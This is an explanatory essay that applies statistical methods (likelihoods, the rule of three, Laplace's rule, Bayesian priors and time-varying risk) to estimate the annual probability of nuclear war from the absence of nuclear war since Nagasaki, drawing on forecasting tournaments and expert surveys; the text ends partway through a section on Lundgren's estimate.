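# Estimating the risk of nuclear war from the absence of nuclear war since 1945

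## What eight decades without nuclear war can rule out

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945, when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days after it bombed Hiroshima. The two attacks killed about 210,000 people, according to figures in *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (Yamaguchi, Associated Press, 2026). The United States and the Soviet Union then built tens of thousands of warheads, other states acquired their own, and nuclear-armed governments have threatened and sometimes fought each other. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists the 2025 clash between India and Pakistan as the first large-scale aerial combat, missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states. That clash ended without a nuclear explosion, as did every crisis before it.

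In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) ask whether the world has been lucky or whether the probability of nuclear war was low all along. Statistics can answer part of this question. The 81 years without nuclear war are good evidence against a high yearly risk, but very poor evidence for distinguishing among low ones. Doctors face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a new drug that has harmed nobody so far.

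### A probability for something that has not happened

The simplest estimate of the annual risk, zero wars divided by 81 years, is zero. This estimate isn't credible, because the same calculation would also have given zero in August 1946, after a single year. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, gives the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accident until July 2000. Until then, its death rate made it the safest aircraft. But it had made so few flights that one crash made it the most dangerous by the same measure.

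Other people conclude that an event without precedent has no meaningful probability, and some of them then put the chance at 50/50. In a guest post for Econlib, Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours answered them by asking for the chance of a total nuclear war in the next 100 years, in the 100 years after that, and in the 200 years together. Anyone who says 50/50 to whatever is unprecedented has to say it for all three periods. But if each century has an even chance of war and the two are independent, the chance over both is 75%. It is 50% only if war in the first century guarantees war in the second and peace guarantees peace, and it is hard to imagine a reason for believing that.

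That rules out 50/50 but doesn't supply another number, and some careful people would rather do without one. In Hellman and Cerf (2021), Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, prefers a qualitative analysis, while Hellman grants the sceptics that nobody can tell a risk of 1% a year from one of 2% but makes a rough estimate anyway. Describing a risk in words can also mislead. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the odds of success for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba at 30% and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good.

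### Which event, and since when

What a count of zero means depends on how nuclear war is defined. From here on, "nuclear war" without a qualifier has the broad sense of any use of nuclear weapons in war after Nagasaki. This covers the spectrum that Scouras (2019) describes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, from one detonation in a remote area to a large-scale exchange. A narrower definition includes only an exchange between two nuclear-armed states. Definitions by death toll are narrower still. Williams and colleagues set their threshold at 10 million deaths, and the Forecasting Research Institute, in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters, asked about the death of more than 10% of humanity, some 800 million people, within five years.

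A nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity is also a use of nuclear weapons, so it cannot be more likely than nuclear use in general. Neither has happened since Nagasaki, so the record cannot show how much their probabilities differ. Experts' estimates differ widely between the two. Williams and colleagues converted earlier surveys into yearly figures. Nuclear experts asked in 1997 about use in combat by 2047 gave a median equivalent to 0.68% a year. For a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office about any nuclear attack within ten years, the figure was 2.2% a year, though Scouras notes that individual answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of a nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity at about 0.11% a year.

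The choice of event also determines when the record starts, because only years in which the event could have happened count. For any use of nuclear weapons in war, the record starts in August 1945, which gives 81 full years by August 2026. For a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, it starts with the first Soviet test in August 1949, which gives 77 years. Hellman, who has a full-scale war in mind, starts in 1955, which would now give 71. He says that moving the date a little does not change the substance, and the calculations below support this.

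Leaving out 1945 itself matters more. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) counts the Second World War as the only nuclear war so far, which gave a rate of one in 72 years at the time of writing, or 1.4% a year. The paper does not adopt this figure, because nuclear weapons did not exist when that war began and only one country had them when it ended, so that country had no retaliation to fear. These are good reasons to treat 1945 as a different situation. Still, starting the count just after the only known nuclear war lowers the estimate, and not all the tournament forecasters did this. Most of those who discussed a base rate took it to be zero, while others took it to be one or two events in 77 years. One team reported that such choices changed its estimates by a factor of ten or more.

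### Eighty-one tosses of a coin

To get from a count to a risk takes a model. Let p be the annual rate, the chance that a nuclear war starts in a given year. Hellman's picture is a coin that the world tosses once a year, with heads for war and tails for none. If p is the same every year, and one year's result has no influence on the next, then the chance of n tails in a row is

(1 − p)^n

Statisticians call this quantity the likelihood of p. It is the probability of the record if p were the true rate, and is easy to confuse with the probability that p is the true rate.

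Wars do not wait for anniversaries, so there is also a continuous version. Cut each year into m short slices and give every slice a chance λ/m of war. As the slices shrink, the chance of getting through T years in peace approaches

e^(−λT)

which is the formula for a Poisson process, the standard model of events that strike at random at a steady average rate. Baum and colleagues use its complement, 1 − e^(−λt), for the chance of at least one war in t years. A rate of 0.1 a year gives 9.5% in one year and 63% in ten. At low rates λ and p are nearly the same number, so it makes little difference which version one uses.

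Both formulas assume a constant rate of nuclear war, which the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 alone gives reason to doubt. They also don't account for the possibility that a large enough war might have left nobody to compile the record.

With those assumptions granted, the likelihoods are these:

| Annual rate | Chance of 81 years without war | Chance of 77 years without war | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
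|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 21% | 87% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.03% | over 99.9% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 10% a year, the chance of getting from Nagasaki to the present without one would be about 1 in 5,000. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, applied the same reasoning to 60 years of mutual nuclear deterrence and found a chance of less than 1 in 500. At 5% a year, the chance since Nagasaki would be about 1 in 64, which is still unlikely. At 2% it would be about 1 in 5, and events with those odds happen often.

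The same test can cast doubt on a real forecast, in this case one about nuclear terrorism rather than nuclear war. Scouras reports that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on an American or European city at 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such attack in the 19 years since then is about 1.4%. Either the estimate was much too high or the danger fell soon after he made it.

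### The upper bound

Where should one draw the line between a rate that the record rules out and one that it merely makes uncomfortable? By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would have produced so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The cut-off then follows from setting the likelihood equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^81 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%

A shortcut gives nearly the same result. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation reduces to np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. For 81 years, that gives 3.7%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients. The exact bound is 3.8% for 77 years and 4.1% counting from 1955, as Hellman does.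 Using a stricter standard of 1% instead of 5% raises the 81-year bound to 5.5%.

The 3.6% is a ceiling, and quoting it as an estimate would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates the difference with a medical example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. The rate that best fits those data is zero, but the rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The data therefore don't show that the new agent is even as safe as the old one. Nuclear history provides fewer than half as many trials.

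The 81 years without nuclear war provide little evidence for distinguishing between low annual rates. An annual rate of 0.1% makes such a period 92% probable and a rate of 1% makes it 44% probable, so the evidence favours the lower rate by only about 2 to 1. By comparison, it favours 1% over 5% by 28 to 1. It favours 0.01% over 0.1% by only 1.08 to 1. If the rate stayed constant, it would take about 331 years without nuclear war since 1945, until 2276, to favour 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1.

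The record cannot distinguish among the low rates, but the differences between them matter in practice. Bunn points out that even one chance in a thousand each year adds up over the long term, and over a century it comes to about 10%. At 1% a year, war within a century is more likely than not. The record also does not count strongly against either survey median. If the 2.2% from the 2005 survey had applied every year since Nagasaki, the chance of no war would have been 16%; with the 0.68% from 1997, it would have been 58%.

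Hellman puts the risk of a full-scale war at around 1% a year, by which he means anything from roughly 0.3% to 3%. He rejects 10% because of the decades of peace. He rejects 0.1% because it would mean that current policies could run for about 1,000 years before such a war, which he finds implausible given what he knows of past crises. He may be right, but his case against 0.1% rests on a judgement about how crises go, and the count of peaceful years provides almost no evidence for it.

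### Before and after the evidence

One can use likelihoods to compare possible rates of nuclear war, but to work out how probable each rate is, one also needs a prior, which is what one believed before seeing the evidence. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, explains the procedure with an urn that holds black and red balls in unknown proportions. The prior is the spread of belief over the possible proportions before anyone draws a ball. If the first ball drawn is black, belief shifts toward the proportions that made a black ball more likely, and the new spread is the posterior.

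Suppose, to simplify, that the urn is either 80% black or 20% black. The first possibility made the black ball four times as probable as the second, so the odds between them shift by a factor of four. The general rule, Bayes's theorem in its odds form, is

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the likelihoods

In the nuclear case, the possible annual rates correspond to the proportions in the urn, and 81 years without nuclear war correspond to the ball. Those 81 years are about twice as likely at an annual rate of 0.1% as at 1%. They are weaker evidence about which of these two rates is correct than one ball is about the contents of that urn.

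The theorem also clears up an ambiguity in phrases like "a 1% chance this year", which can describe either a fixed chance or a person's confidence. A coin with a fixed 1% chance of heads keeps that chance however many tails come up, but a person's confidence can change. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* gives the example of someone who now puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and might lower that figure after 50 more years without one. This can be reasonable even if the underlying risk stays the same, because the person was unsure what that risk was, and each year without nuclear war makes the higher possible values a little less credible.

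How far the estimate should fall depends on where it started. Suppose one person at first thinks annual risks of 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, and another favours 1% by 10 to 1. After 81 years without nuclear war, the first favours 0.1% by about 2 to 1, while the second still favours 1% by nearly 5 to 1. Both have reasoned correctly, and further calculation from the same record cannot settle their disagreement, because the record changes both their odds by the same factor. Anyone who wants a single figure for the annual rate therefore has to choose starting weights, and Laplace's rule of succession is the best-known way to do so.

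## How a prior turns zero wars into an annual rate

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He reckoned that the sun had risen on each of the past 1,826,213 days, or 5,000 years. According to *A Natural Law of Succession*, he concluded that the chance of it rising the next morning was 1 − 1/1,826,215, where the denominator is the number of days plus two. The same calculation for 81 years without nuclear war gives a 1/83 chance, or about 1.2%, of one in the coming year.

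Some influential statisticians found results like the sunrise figure so absurd that they gave up on Bayesian inference altogether. Laplace himself pointed out that his calculation left out everything astronomers know about why the sun rises. The 1.2% likewise leaves out deterrence, crises and the size of arsenals, since it is calculated from only the number 81 and a prior.

### Where the 83 comes from

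Laplace's prior is uniform. Imagine somebody in August 1945 who finds every annual rate p from 0 to 1 equally credible. For this person, the chance of n peaceful years in a row is the likelihood (1 − p)^n averaged over all those rates:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of 81 peaceful years in a row is 1/82, and the chance of 82 is 1/83. Dividing the second by the first gives 82/83, the chance that the 82nd year is peaceful if the first 81 were. The chance of war in that year is therefore 1/83. The general formula for S wars in n years, (S+1)/(n+2), is equivalent to adding one imaginary year with a war and one imaginary peaceful year to the real record.

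The 1.2% is the mean of the posterior, which is lopsided. Half of the probability lies below 0.84%, and a thin tail extends past 3.6%. Winkler and colleagues explain why the mean is the right summary for predicting a single future trial, using the case of Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having a disorder was about 2% if the rule-of-three ceiling was used as the test's false-positive rate, and 5% if the posterior mean was used. The ceiling looks cautious, but it made the disorder seem less likely because it assumed more false positives.

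### Other ways of claiming to know nothing

A uniform prior is one member of a family called beta distributions. A Beta(a, b) prior is equivalent to having already seen a wars in a + b years, and after n peaceful years its mean is

a/(a + b + n)

Laplace's prior is Beta(1, 1). Many statisticians prefer the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives equivalent results whether the risk is expressed as a probability or as odds. Its estimate is 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year, about half of Laplace's figure. A third prior, Beta(0, 0), adds no imaginary data and returns the estimate to zero.

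All of these priors are called "noninformative". With plenty of data, the choice among them would hardly matter, but with no events it matters a great deal, and Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can call the result objective. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the uniform prior. But Winkler and colleagues point out that all such symmetric priors put half of the belief above p = 0.5. In the nuclear case, that means giving even odds that the yearly chance of war was over 50%. This would have been an extreme view even in 1945, and anyone who held it with a uniform prior would have given the peaceful record that followed a chance of only 1 in 82.

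Forecasters who use Laplace's rule sometimes correct for this by judgment. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the danger to people living in London. One member, Nuño Sempere, counted from 1953 and got 1/71, or 1.4% a year, for a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. He then halved it, commenting that "Laplace tends to overestimate stuff". The result, 0.70%, is close to the 0.71% that the Jeffreys prior would have given him. The group's combined estimate was 0.8%.

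The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament of the same year gave broadly similar results. The 37 superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting) who answered the question gave a median probability of 4% that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by the end of 2030. Laplace's rule would have given nearly 10% for any use of nuclear weapons over those eight years, and the Jeffreys prior about 5%.

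### How long is a trial?

A deeper problem with the rule is that its answer depends on how time is divided into trials. Coin tosses are separate trials, but the period since 1945 can be divided into years, decades or any other unit. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the probability of another decade without one. They apply the same rule to the same data, but the first counts the decade as one trial and gets 2/3, while the second counts ten one-year trials and gets 11/21.

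Applied to nuclear war, the discrepancy looks like this. Treat the 81 years as one long trial without a war, and the chance of war in the next 81 years is 1/(1 + 2), or one in three. Cut the period into N equal trials, and the chance becomes

N/(2N + 1)

which is 40% for two trials and 49.7% for 81. As the trials get ever shorter it approaches one half.

The cause is the prior. A uniform prior over the chance of nuclear war per 81 years implies a 1 in 2 chance that the whole period passes without one, while a uniform prior over the chance per year implies only a 1 in 82 chance. Choosing the unit of time therefore also means choosing how dangerous to assume the world was before looking at the record.

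Sevilla and Erdil wanted a rule that gives the same answer in any unit. For an event that has never happened, they take the shortest possible trials. Cut each year into m slices, so that T years of peace make mT trials without a war. By the averaging formula above, the chance of another t years of peace is

(mT + 1)/(mT + mt + 1)

As m grows, the ones stop mattering and m cancels, which leaves

P(no war in t years) = T/(T + t) = 1/(1 + t/T)

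With T = 81, the chance of at least one war in the next year is 1/82, which is still 1.2%. The chance is 10/91, or 11%, for the next ten years and one half for the next 81 years. The correction barely changes the yearly figure because one year is short compared with 81, but it makes a real difference over decades or generations.

The formula's inventors first chose a prior proportional to 1/λ, the only one that keeps its shape when the unit of time changes. This prior works once there has been at least one event. With none, it puts so much probability near zero that the chance of future peace comes out as exactly 1, which they call absurd. To avoid this, they add a "virtual success", in this case one imaginary nuclear war. They warn that this makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the formula gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the observation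 period has been short. They also derive the formula from assumptions about how long the wait for the first event will be, but that derivation assumes the event will eventually happen.

The 1.2% is close to one imaginary war divided by 81 real years, so it depends on the convention of counting that war as well as on the historical record.

### How much of the answer is the prior?

It is easier to see what the convention does by replacing it with an explicit opinion. For a continuous rate λ, the convenient family is the gamma distribution. A Gamma(a, b) prior has a mean of a/b and is equivalent to having seen a wars in b years. T years of peace add T to the second number and nothing to the first, so the posterior mean is

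a/(b + T)

The ratio a/b fixes the starting estimate. For a given ratio, a smaller a spreads belief more widely, with more of it close to zero. These are the estimates after 81 years of peace:

| Starting estimate | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.58% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 1% a year | 0.38% | 0.55% | 0.71% |
| 0.1% a year | 0.086% | 0.093% | 0.096% |

In the middle column, someone who began at 10% a year has come down to 1.1%, a ninefold drop, and the new estimate depends mostly on the record. Someone who began at 0.1% has come down only to 0.09%, because the prior was already worth 1,000 years of observation and the record adds just 81. The two estimates started a factor of 100 apart and are still a factor of 12 apart.

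The starting estimate doesn't determine the final one either, as the top row shows, and a log-uniform prior is a stronger example. This prior gives every power of ten the same weight, so a rate between 0.01% and 0.1% is as credible as one between 1% and 10%. That is reasonable for someone unsure of even the order of magnitude, but the range needs a floor. If it runs from 10^−4 a year (one war in 10,000 years) to 1 a year, the starting estimate is about 11%, close to that in the top row, but after 81 years without nuclear war it falls to 0.3%. With a floor of 10^−5 it falls to 0.2%, and with 10^−6 to 0.14%. Without any floor it would fall to zero, the problem that led Sevilla and Erdil to add a virtual success.

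Rates this low all make zero wars since 1945 almost equally likely, so the record can't determine where to put the floor. The analyst has to choose it on other grounds, and the choice changes the estimate by a third or more.

The choice of prior matters less when there are more events. Sevilla and Erdil apply both Laplace's rule and their 1/λ prior to Chilean earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above. Using only the three latest quakes, the two methods give chances of 24% and 38% that no such earthquake will strike in the 7.5 years to 2030. Using 14 quakes going back to 1906, they give 40% and 44%. The nuclear record has no events since Nagasaki, which is the case where the choice of prior matters most.

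Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend an informative prior, which states what a person really believed before seeing the data. They suggest asking for a best estimate and a value that the true rate is very unlikely to exceed, then fitting a curve to both. For the new contrast agent, they start from the old agent's risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimate is 0.022%. Laplace's rule would have given 0.59%, more than 25 times as much.

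For nuclear war, there is no old agent whose rate could serve as the prior, and using expert opinion risks counting the same evidence twice. Williams and colleagues converted the median answer in a 1997 survey of nuclear experts to 0.68% a year. Those experts knew that half a century had passed without a nuclear war, and presumably allowed for it, so only the 29 years since the survey are new evidence. With a = 1, those years lower the estimate from 0.68% to 0.57%. Using all 81 years would count most of them twice and give 0.44%.

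### Does 1945 count?

The calculations so far use a count of zero events, as does an analysis that CNN (2022) published. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament preferred to count Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a single event. Counting them as two would be harder to defend, because the formulas require independent events and the same air force dropped both bombs within three days.

Sevilla and Erdil offer a rule for such cases, which depends on how one picked the start of the record. Suppose a person starts the clock in August 1945 because that is when the first nuclear attack took place. The record was then bound to open with an attack. Something that was certain to be in the data carries no information about the rate, so they drop it, and the yearly figure stays at 1.2%. Suppose instead that the clock starts at a date chosen for some other reason, such as the first nuclear test on 16 July 1945,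 when an attack first became possible. Now the record might have contained no attack, and the fact that it does contain one is evidence. With S events in a fixed window, their formula is

P(no war in t years) = (1 + t/T)^−(S+1)

For one event in 81 years, the chance of war in the next year is 2.4%, double the earlier figure.

The argument for a fixed window is sound, but the result assumes that the risk was the same in 1945 as in every year since. That is hard to believe, because the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test. At a steady 2.4% a year, the chance of an attack within those three weeks would have been about 1 in 700. It is much more likely that the risk was higher in the summer of 1945, when a country at war had just finished a weapon it had built to use in that war.

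There are reasons to set 1945 apart besides the American monopoly that Baum and colleagues cite. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) calls its relevance to the present "highly questionable", not least because Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed. The United States therefore could not use a nuclear threat to make Japan surrender, as a nuclear power could try to do today.

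The 1945 bombings should have no weight in an estimate of the risk of an exchange between two nuclear-armed states, because the record for such exchanges starts only in 1949. Whether they should count toward the risk of any use in war is less clear. The scenario that forecasters in the 2022 tournament mentioned most often was Russian use of nuclear weapons over Ukraine. Like the 1945 bombings, that would be an attack by a nuclear-armed country on one without nuclear weapons, in the middle of a conventional war. Someone worried mainly about that kind of event has some reason to give 1945 some weight and raise the estimate above 1.2%, though probably not all the way to 2.4%.

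### From one year to a hundred

Once people have a yearly figure, they tend to compound it. At 1/82 a year, the chance of 100 peaceful years would be (81/82)^100, or 29%, so the chance of war within a century would be 71%. Sevilla and Erdil's formula, which produced the 1/82, gives 100/181, or 55%, for the same century.

The 71% figure doesn't follow from the belief behind the 1/82, because it treats an average of many possible rates as the known rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that the true rate is either 0.2% or 2.2% a year and the two are equally credible. The chance of war next year is their average, 1.2%. A century has an 82% chance of passing in peace at the lower rate and an 11% chance at the higher rate. These average 46%, so the chance of war within the century is 54%. Compounding 1.2% would give 70%, which is too high because it ignores the possibility that the rate is 0.2% every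 year, and that possibility accounts for most of the chance of a peaceful century.

The same thing shows up year by year. In Sevilla and Erdil's formula the chance of a peaceful century is a product of yearly chances:

81/82 × 82/83 × 83/84 × … × 180/181 = 81/181

The estimated yearly risk falls with each peaceful year, from 1 in 82 for the first year to 1 in 181 for the hundredth. Compounding the first year's risk instead keeps it at 1 in 82 throughout.

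Economists have met this problem when studying patience. A person who might lose a promised reward while waiting should value it according to the chance that it will still be there. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains that this chance falls exponentially only if the person knows the hazard rate, and that Sozou (1998) proposed an exponential prior over an unknown rate. Averaging over that prior gives a curve of the form 1/(1 + t/T), the same as Sevilla and Erdil's, which drops quickly at first and then levels off.

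The size of the error depends on the prior:

| Starting point, followed by 81 peaceful years | War in the next year | Next 100 years, compounded | Next 100 years, rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Erdil, zero events | 1.2% | 71% | 55% |
| Sevilla and Erdil, 1945 counted | 2.4% | 91% | 80% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 46% | 33% |
| Log-uniform prior, floor 10^−4 | 0.3% | 25% | 19% |
| Gamma prior, a = 1, starting at 0.1% | 0.09% | 8.8% | 8.5% |

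The error almost disappears in the last row, because a person with that prior was already fairly sure the rate was low. Another century of peace would not change their estimate much.

In July 2026, the physicist David Gross put the annual probability of nuclear war at about 2% and concluded that "the half-life of civilization is 34 years" (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, 2026). The compounding is correct for a rate of exactly 2%, since 0.98^34 is almost exactly one half. But Gross called the 2% an estimate, and if the uncertainty around it has the exponential shape that Sozou proposed, the time at which the chance of war reaches 50% moves from 34 years to 49. Gross also thinks the risk has doubled since the end of the twentieth century. If he is right, the 81 years are not all evidence about the same annual rate, and no choice of prior can fix that.

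## Near misses and a risk that changes over time

Every estimate so far assumes that the annual risk of nuclear war was the same in the 1950s as in the 2020s. Hellman also uses a constant rate, but he doesn't think it describes the past. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, which would make it nearly 80 times as dangerous as the average month. He keeps the constant rate because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

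This defence works if dangerous periods occur at random. Suppose each year's risk is drawn independently from the same distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high. The chance of n peaceful years is then still (1 − p)^n, where p is the average risk. A spike like the one in 1962 therefore doesn't invalidate the earlier calculations, but a lasting rise or fall in the average risk does.

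### What zero wars can limit

Let λ(s) be the annual rate at time s. The chance of getting through T years without a nuclear war is

e^(−Λ), where Λ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(s) ds

Λ is the risk added up over the whole period, or the average number of nuclear wars expected. At the usual 5% significance level, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 rules out any pattern of risk over time that implies more than about three expected wars.

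The same total risk gives the same probability of no nuclear war since 1945, however that risk was spread over the years. It could have been 3.7% in each of the 81 years, or nearly all of it could have fallen in the autumn of 1962. The probability of no war is 5% in both cases, but today's annual risk is 3.7% in the first and close to zero in the second.

Estimating today's rate requires an assumption about how dangerous past years were compared with present ones. Suppose that each year from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the end of 1991 was five times as dangerous as a year since. The 42 Cold War years then count as 210 years at today's risk, and adding the 35 years since gives 245. With a uniform prior on the rate, the estimate is one divided by this total. The estimated present rate is therefore 1/245, or about 0.4% per year, and the Cold War rate is five times that, or about 2% per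 year.

Someone who thinks the present is five times as dangerous as the Cold War can use the same method. The 42 Cold War years then count as 8.4, the total is about 43, and the present rate is 2.3%. David Gross believes in a smaller increase, a doubling of the risk since the end of the twentieth century. If the risk doubled at the end of 2000, the 81 years since Nagasaki count as 53 and the present rate is 1.9%, close to his own estimate of 2%.

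Others may have no view on whether the risk rose or fell, but think that the world of 1955 has little to teach about the world of 2026. They can make older years count for less. With a half-life of 20 years, a peaceful year 20 years ago counts as half a year, and one 40 years ago as a quarter. The whole period then adds up to

(20 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−77/20)) ≈ 27 years

and the estimate rises to 3.7%.

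| Assumption about the years since August 1949 | Equivalent years at today's risk | Estimate of today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War years five times as dangerous | 245 | 0.4% |
| Constant risk | 77 | 1.3% |
| Cold War years one-fifth as dangerous | 43 | 2.3% |
| Older years discounted, 20-year half-life | 27 | 3.7% |

The last row gives the highest estimate, although it doesn't assume that the risk has risen. Discounting gives less weight to the years of peace, so the flat prior, which favours high rates, has more influence. With this half-life, even a thousand peaceful years would count as only 29, so the estimate could never fall below 3.5%. A prior equivalent to observing one war in 100 years would give 0.8% with the discounted record and 0.6% with the full one. Discounting is reasonable, but combining it with a flat prior produces an estimate that mostly reflects the prior.

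### Can anyone detect a change?

No nuclear war has occurred since 1945, either before or after 1991, so the count cannot show whether the rate changed then. Even for conventional wars, which are more numerous, statisticians have argued for years over whether they became rarer or smaller after 1945.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset published a sceptical answer in 2018, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) sets out the test. It covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counts the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Before 1940 a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003 there were only five, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the drop, Clauset kept the real starting dates, gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes, and repeated this many times. In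 62% of these simulated histories, some stretch of at least 64 years was as peaceful as 1940 to 2003.

He then estimated that, if large wars kept starting at the post-1940 pace, the peace would have to last about another 100 years before it could be distinguished from chance at the 5% level and count as a trend. In an interview with Nautilus, he put the figure at 100 to 140 years and said that a model that included who fought, where and why might shorten the wait.

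Failing to detect a change doesn't show that there was none. Clauset accepts that 95 wars are a small sample and concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. Other teams have searched for the date at which the distribution of battle deaths shifted. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, found that 1950 was the most likely date. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found shifts around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994.

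Part of the disagreement is over whether to divide war deaths by world population. This approximates a person's chance of dying in a war, but Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that almost any series divided by it will seem to decline. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found some evidence of a decline from 1947 onwards in the adjusted figures, but none in the raw ones. Clauset's objection is weaker against the shifts around 1910 and 1950, because Fagan and colleagues found them in both the raw and the adjusted data.

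Even if war did change around 1950, that would reveal little about whether the risk of nuclear war has changed since, because the nuclear record only begins around then. Of the dates proposed, only 1994 would be relevant to that question, and battle deaths are at best an indirect guide to the chance of nuclear war.

The remaining evidence, on weapons and politics, is mixed. In June 2026, AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* reported that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated there were 12,187 warheads worldwide. The total is still falling slowly, but SIPRI expects stockpiles to start growing as dismantling slows and new deployments speed up. Its director said that nuclear risks were rising and pointed to the breakdown of arms control agreements. Europe Sun's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026)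 reports SIPRI's estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert. It also says that in May 2025 India struck Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, and that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

People who know this history well still disagree about whether the risk has risen or fallen. In 2022 the Samotsvety forecasters appeared to start from a published estimate of 0.38% a year for a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia and to lower it, citing new ways to de-escalate and lessons from close calls. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist who had worked on arms control in the US Senate, raised the same estimate to 0.65%. He and Rosenberg replied to the forecasters that the hotline they cited dates from 1963, and that treaties which made each side's forces more predictable had since collapsed.

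### When the coin teeters

We can learn more from the record by looking at how each peaceful year stayed peaceful. Hellman compares two tosses of his coin, one that falls straight onto tails and one that teeters on its edge first. Both count as tails, but the second is a reason to think heads was a real possibility.

Engineers use partial failures in this way. In the Concorde disaster, a tyre burst, the debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Before then, Concorde's tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. Engineers could have used data from other aircraft to estimate how likely a ruptured tank was to cause a fire, and how likely a fire was to cause a crash.

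Hellman published a similar breakdown of nuclear war in 2008. As Baum and colleagues describe it, the annual rate of a full-scale war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban one is

λ = λ_IE × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

Here λ_IE is the annual rate of events that could set off such a crisis, and P₁ is the chance that such an event does so. P₂ is the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P₃ is the chance that this first use grows into full-scale war. Hellman estimated λ_IE as 0.06 a year and P₁ as 0.33 from history, but could only give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for each of P₂ and P₃.

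Multiplying these numbers gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Leaving out the last step gives 0.2% to 1%, which is the right range to compare with estimates for any use of nuclear weapons. Both ranges cover only one route to nuclear war, so the total risk must be higher. Their width comes entirely from the steps that nobody has seen happen. Baum and colleagues add that the first two numbers are also uncertain, since they rest on three events, only one of which became a full crisis. With slightly different luck, there could have been one or five of these events instead of three.

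Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war. They don't score how close each one came, because experts disagree too much. Some historians think many incidents came very close, and others that none since 1945 did. For example, accounts differ on how close the Soviet submarine B-59 came to firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships, unaware of the torpedo, dropped depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. In some accounts its captain ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In others the crew never came close to firing. Hellman suggests a 25% chance of launch if the first version is true.

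### Lundgren's estimate

Lundgren tried to estimate the total risk from such judgements, starting with the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1%. Lundgren averaged the midpoint of Kennedy's range with Bundy's figure and got 21.3%.

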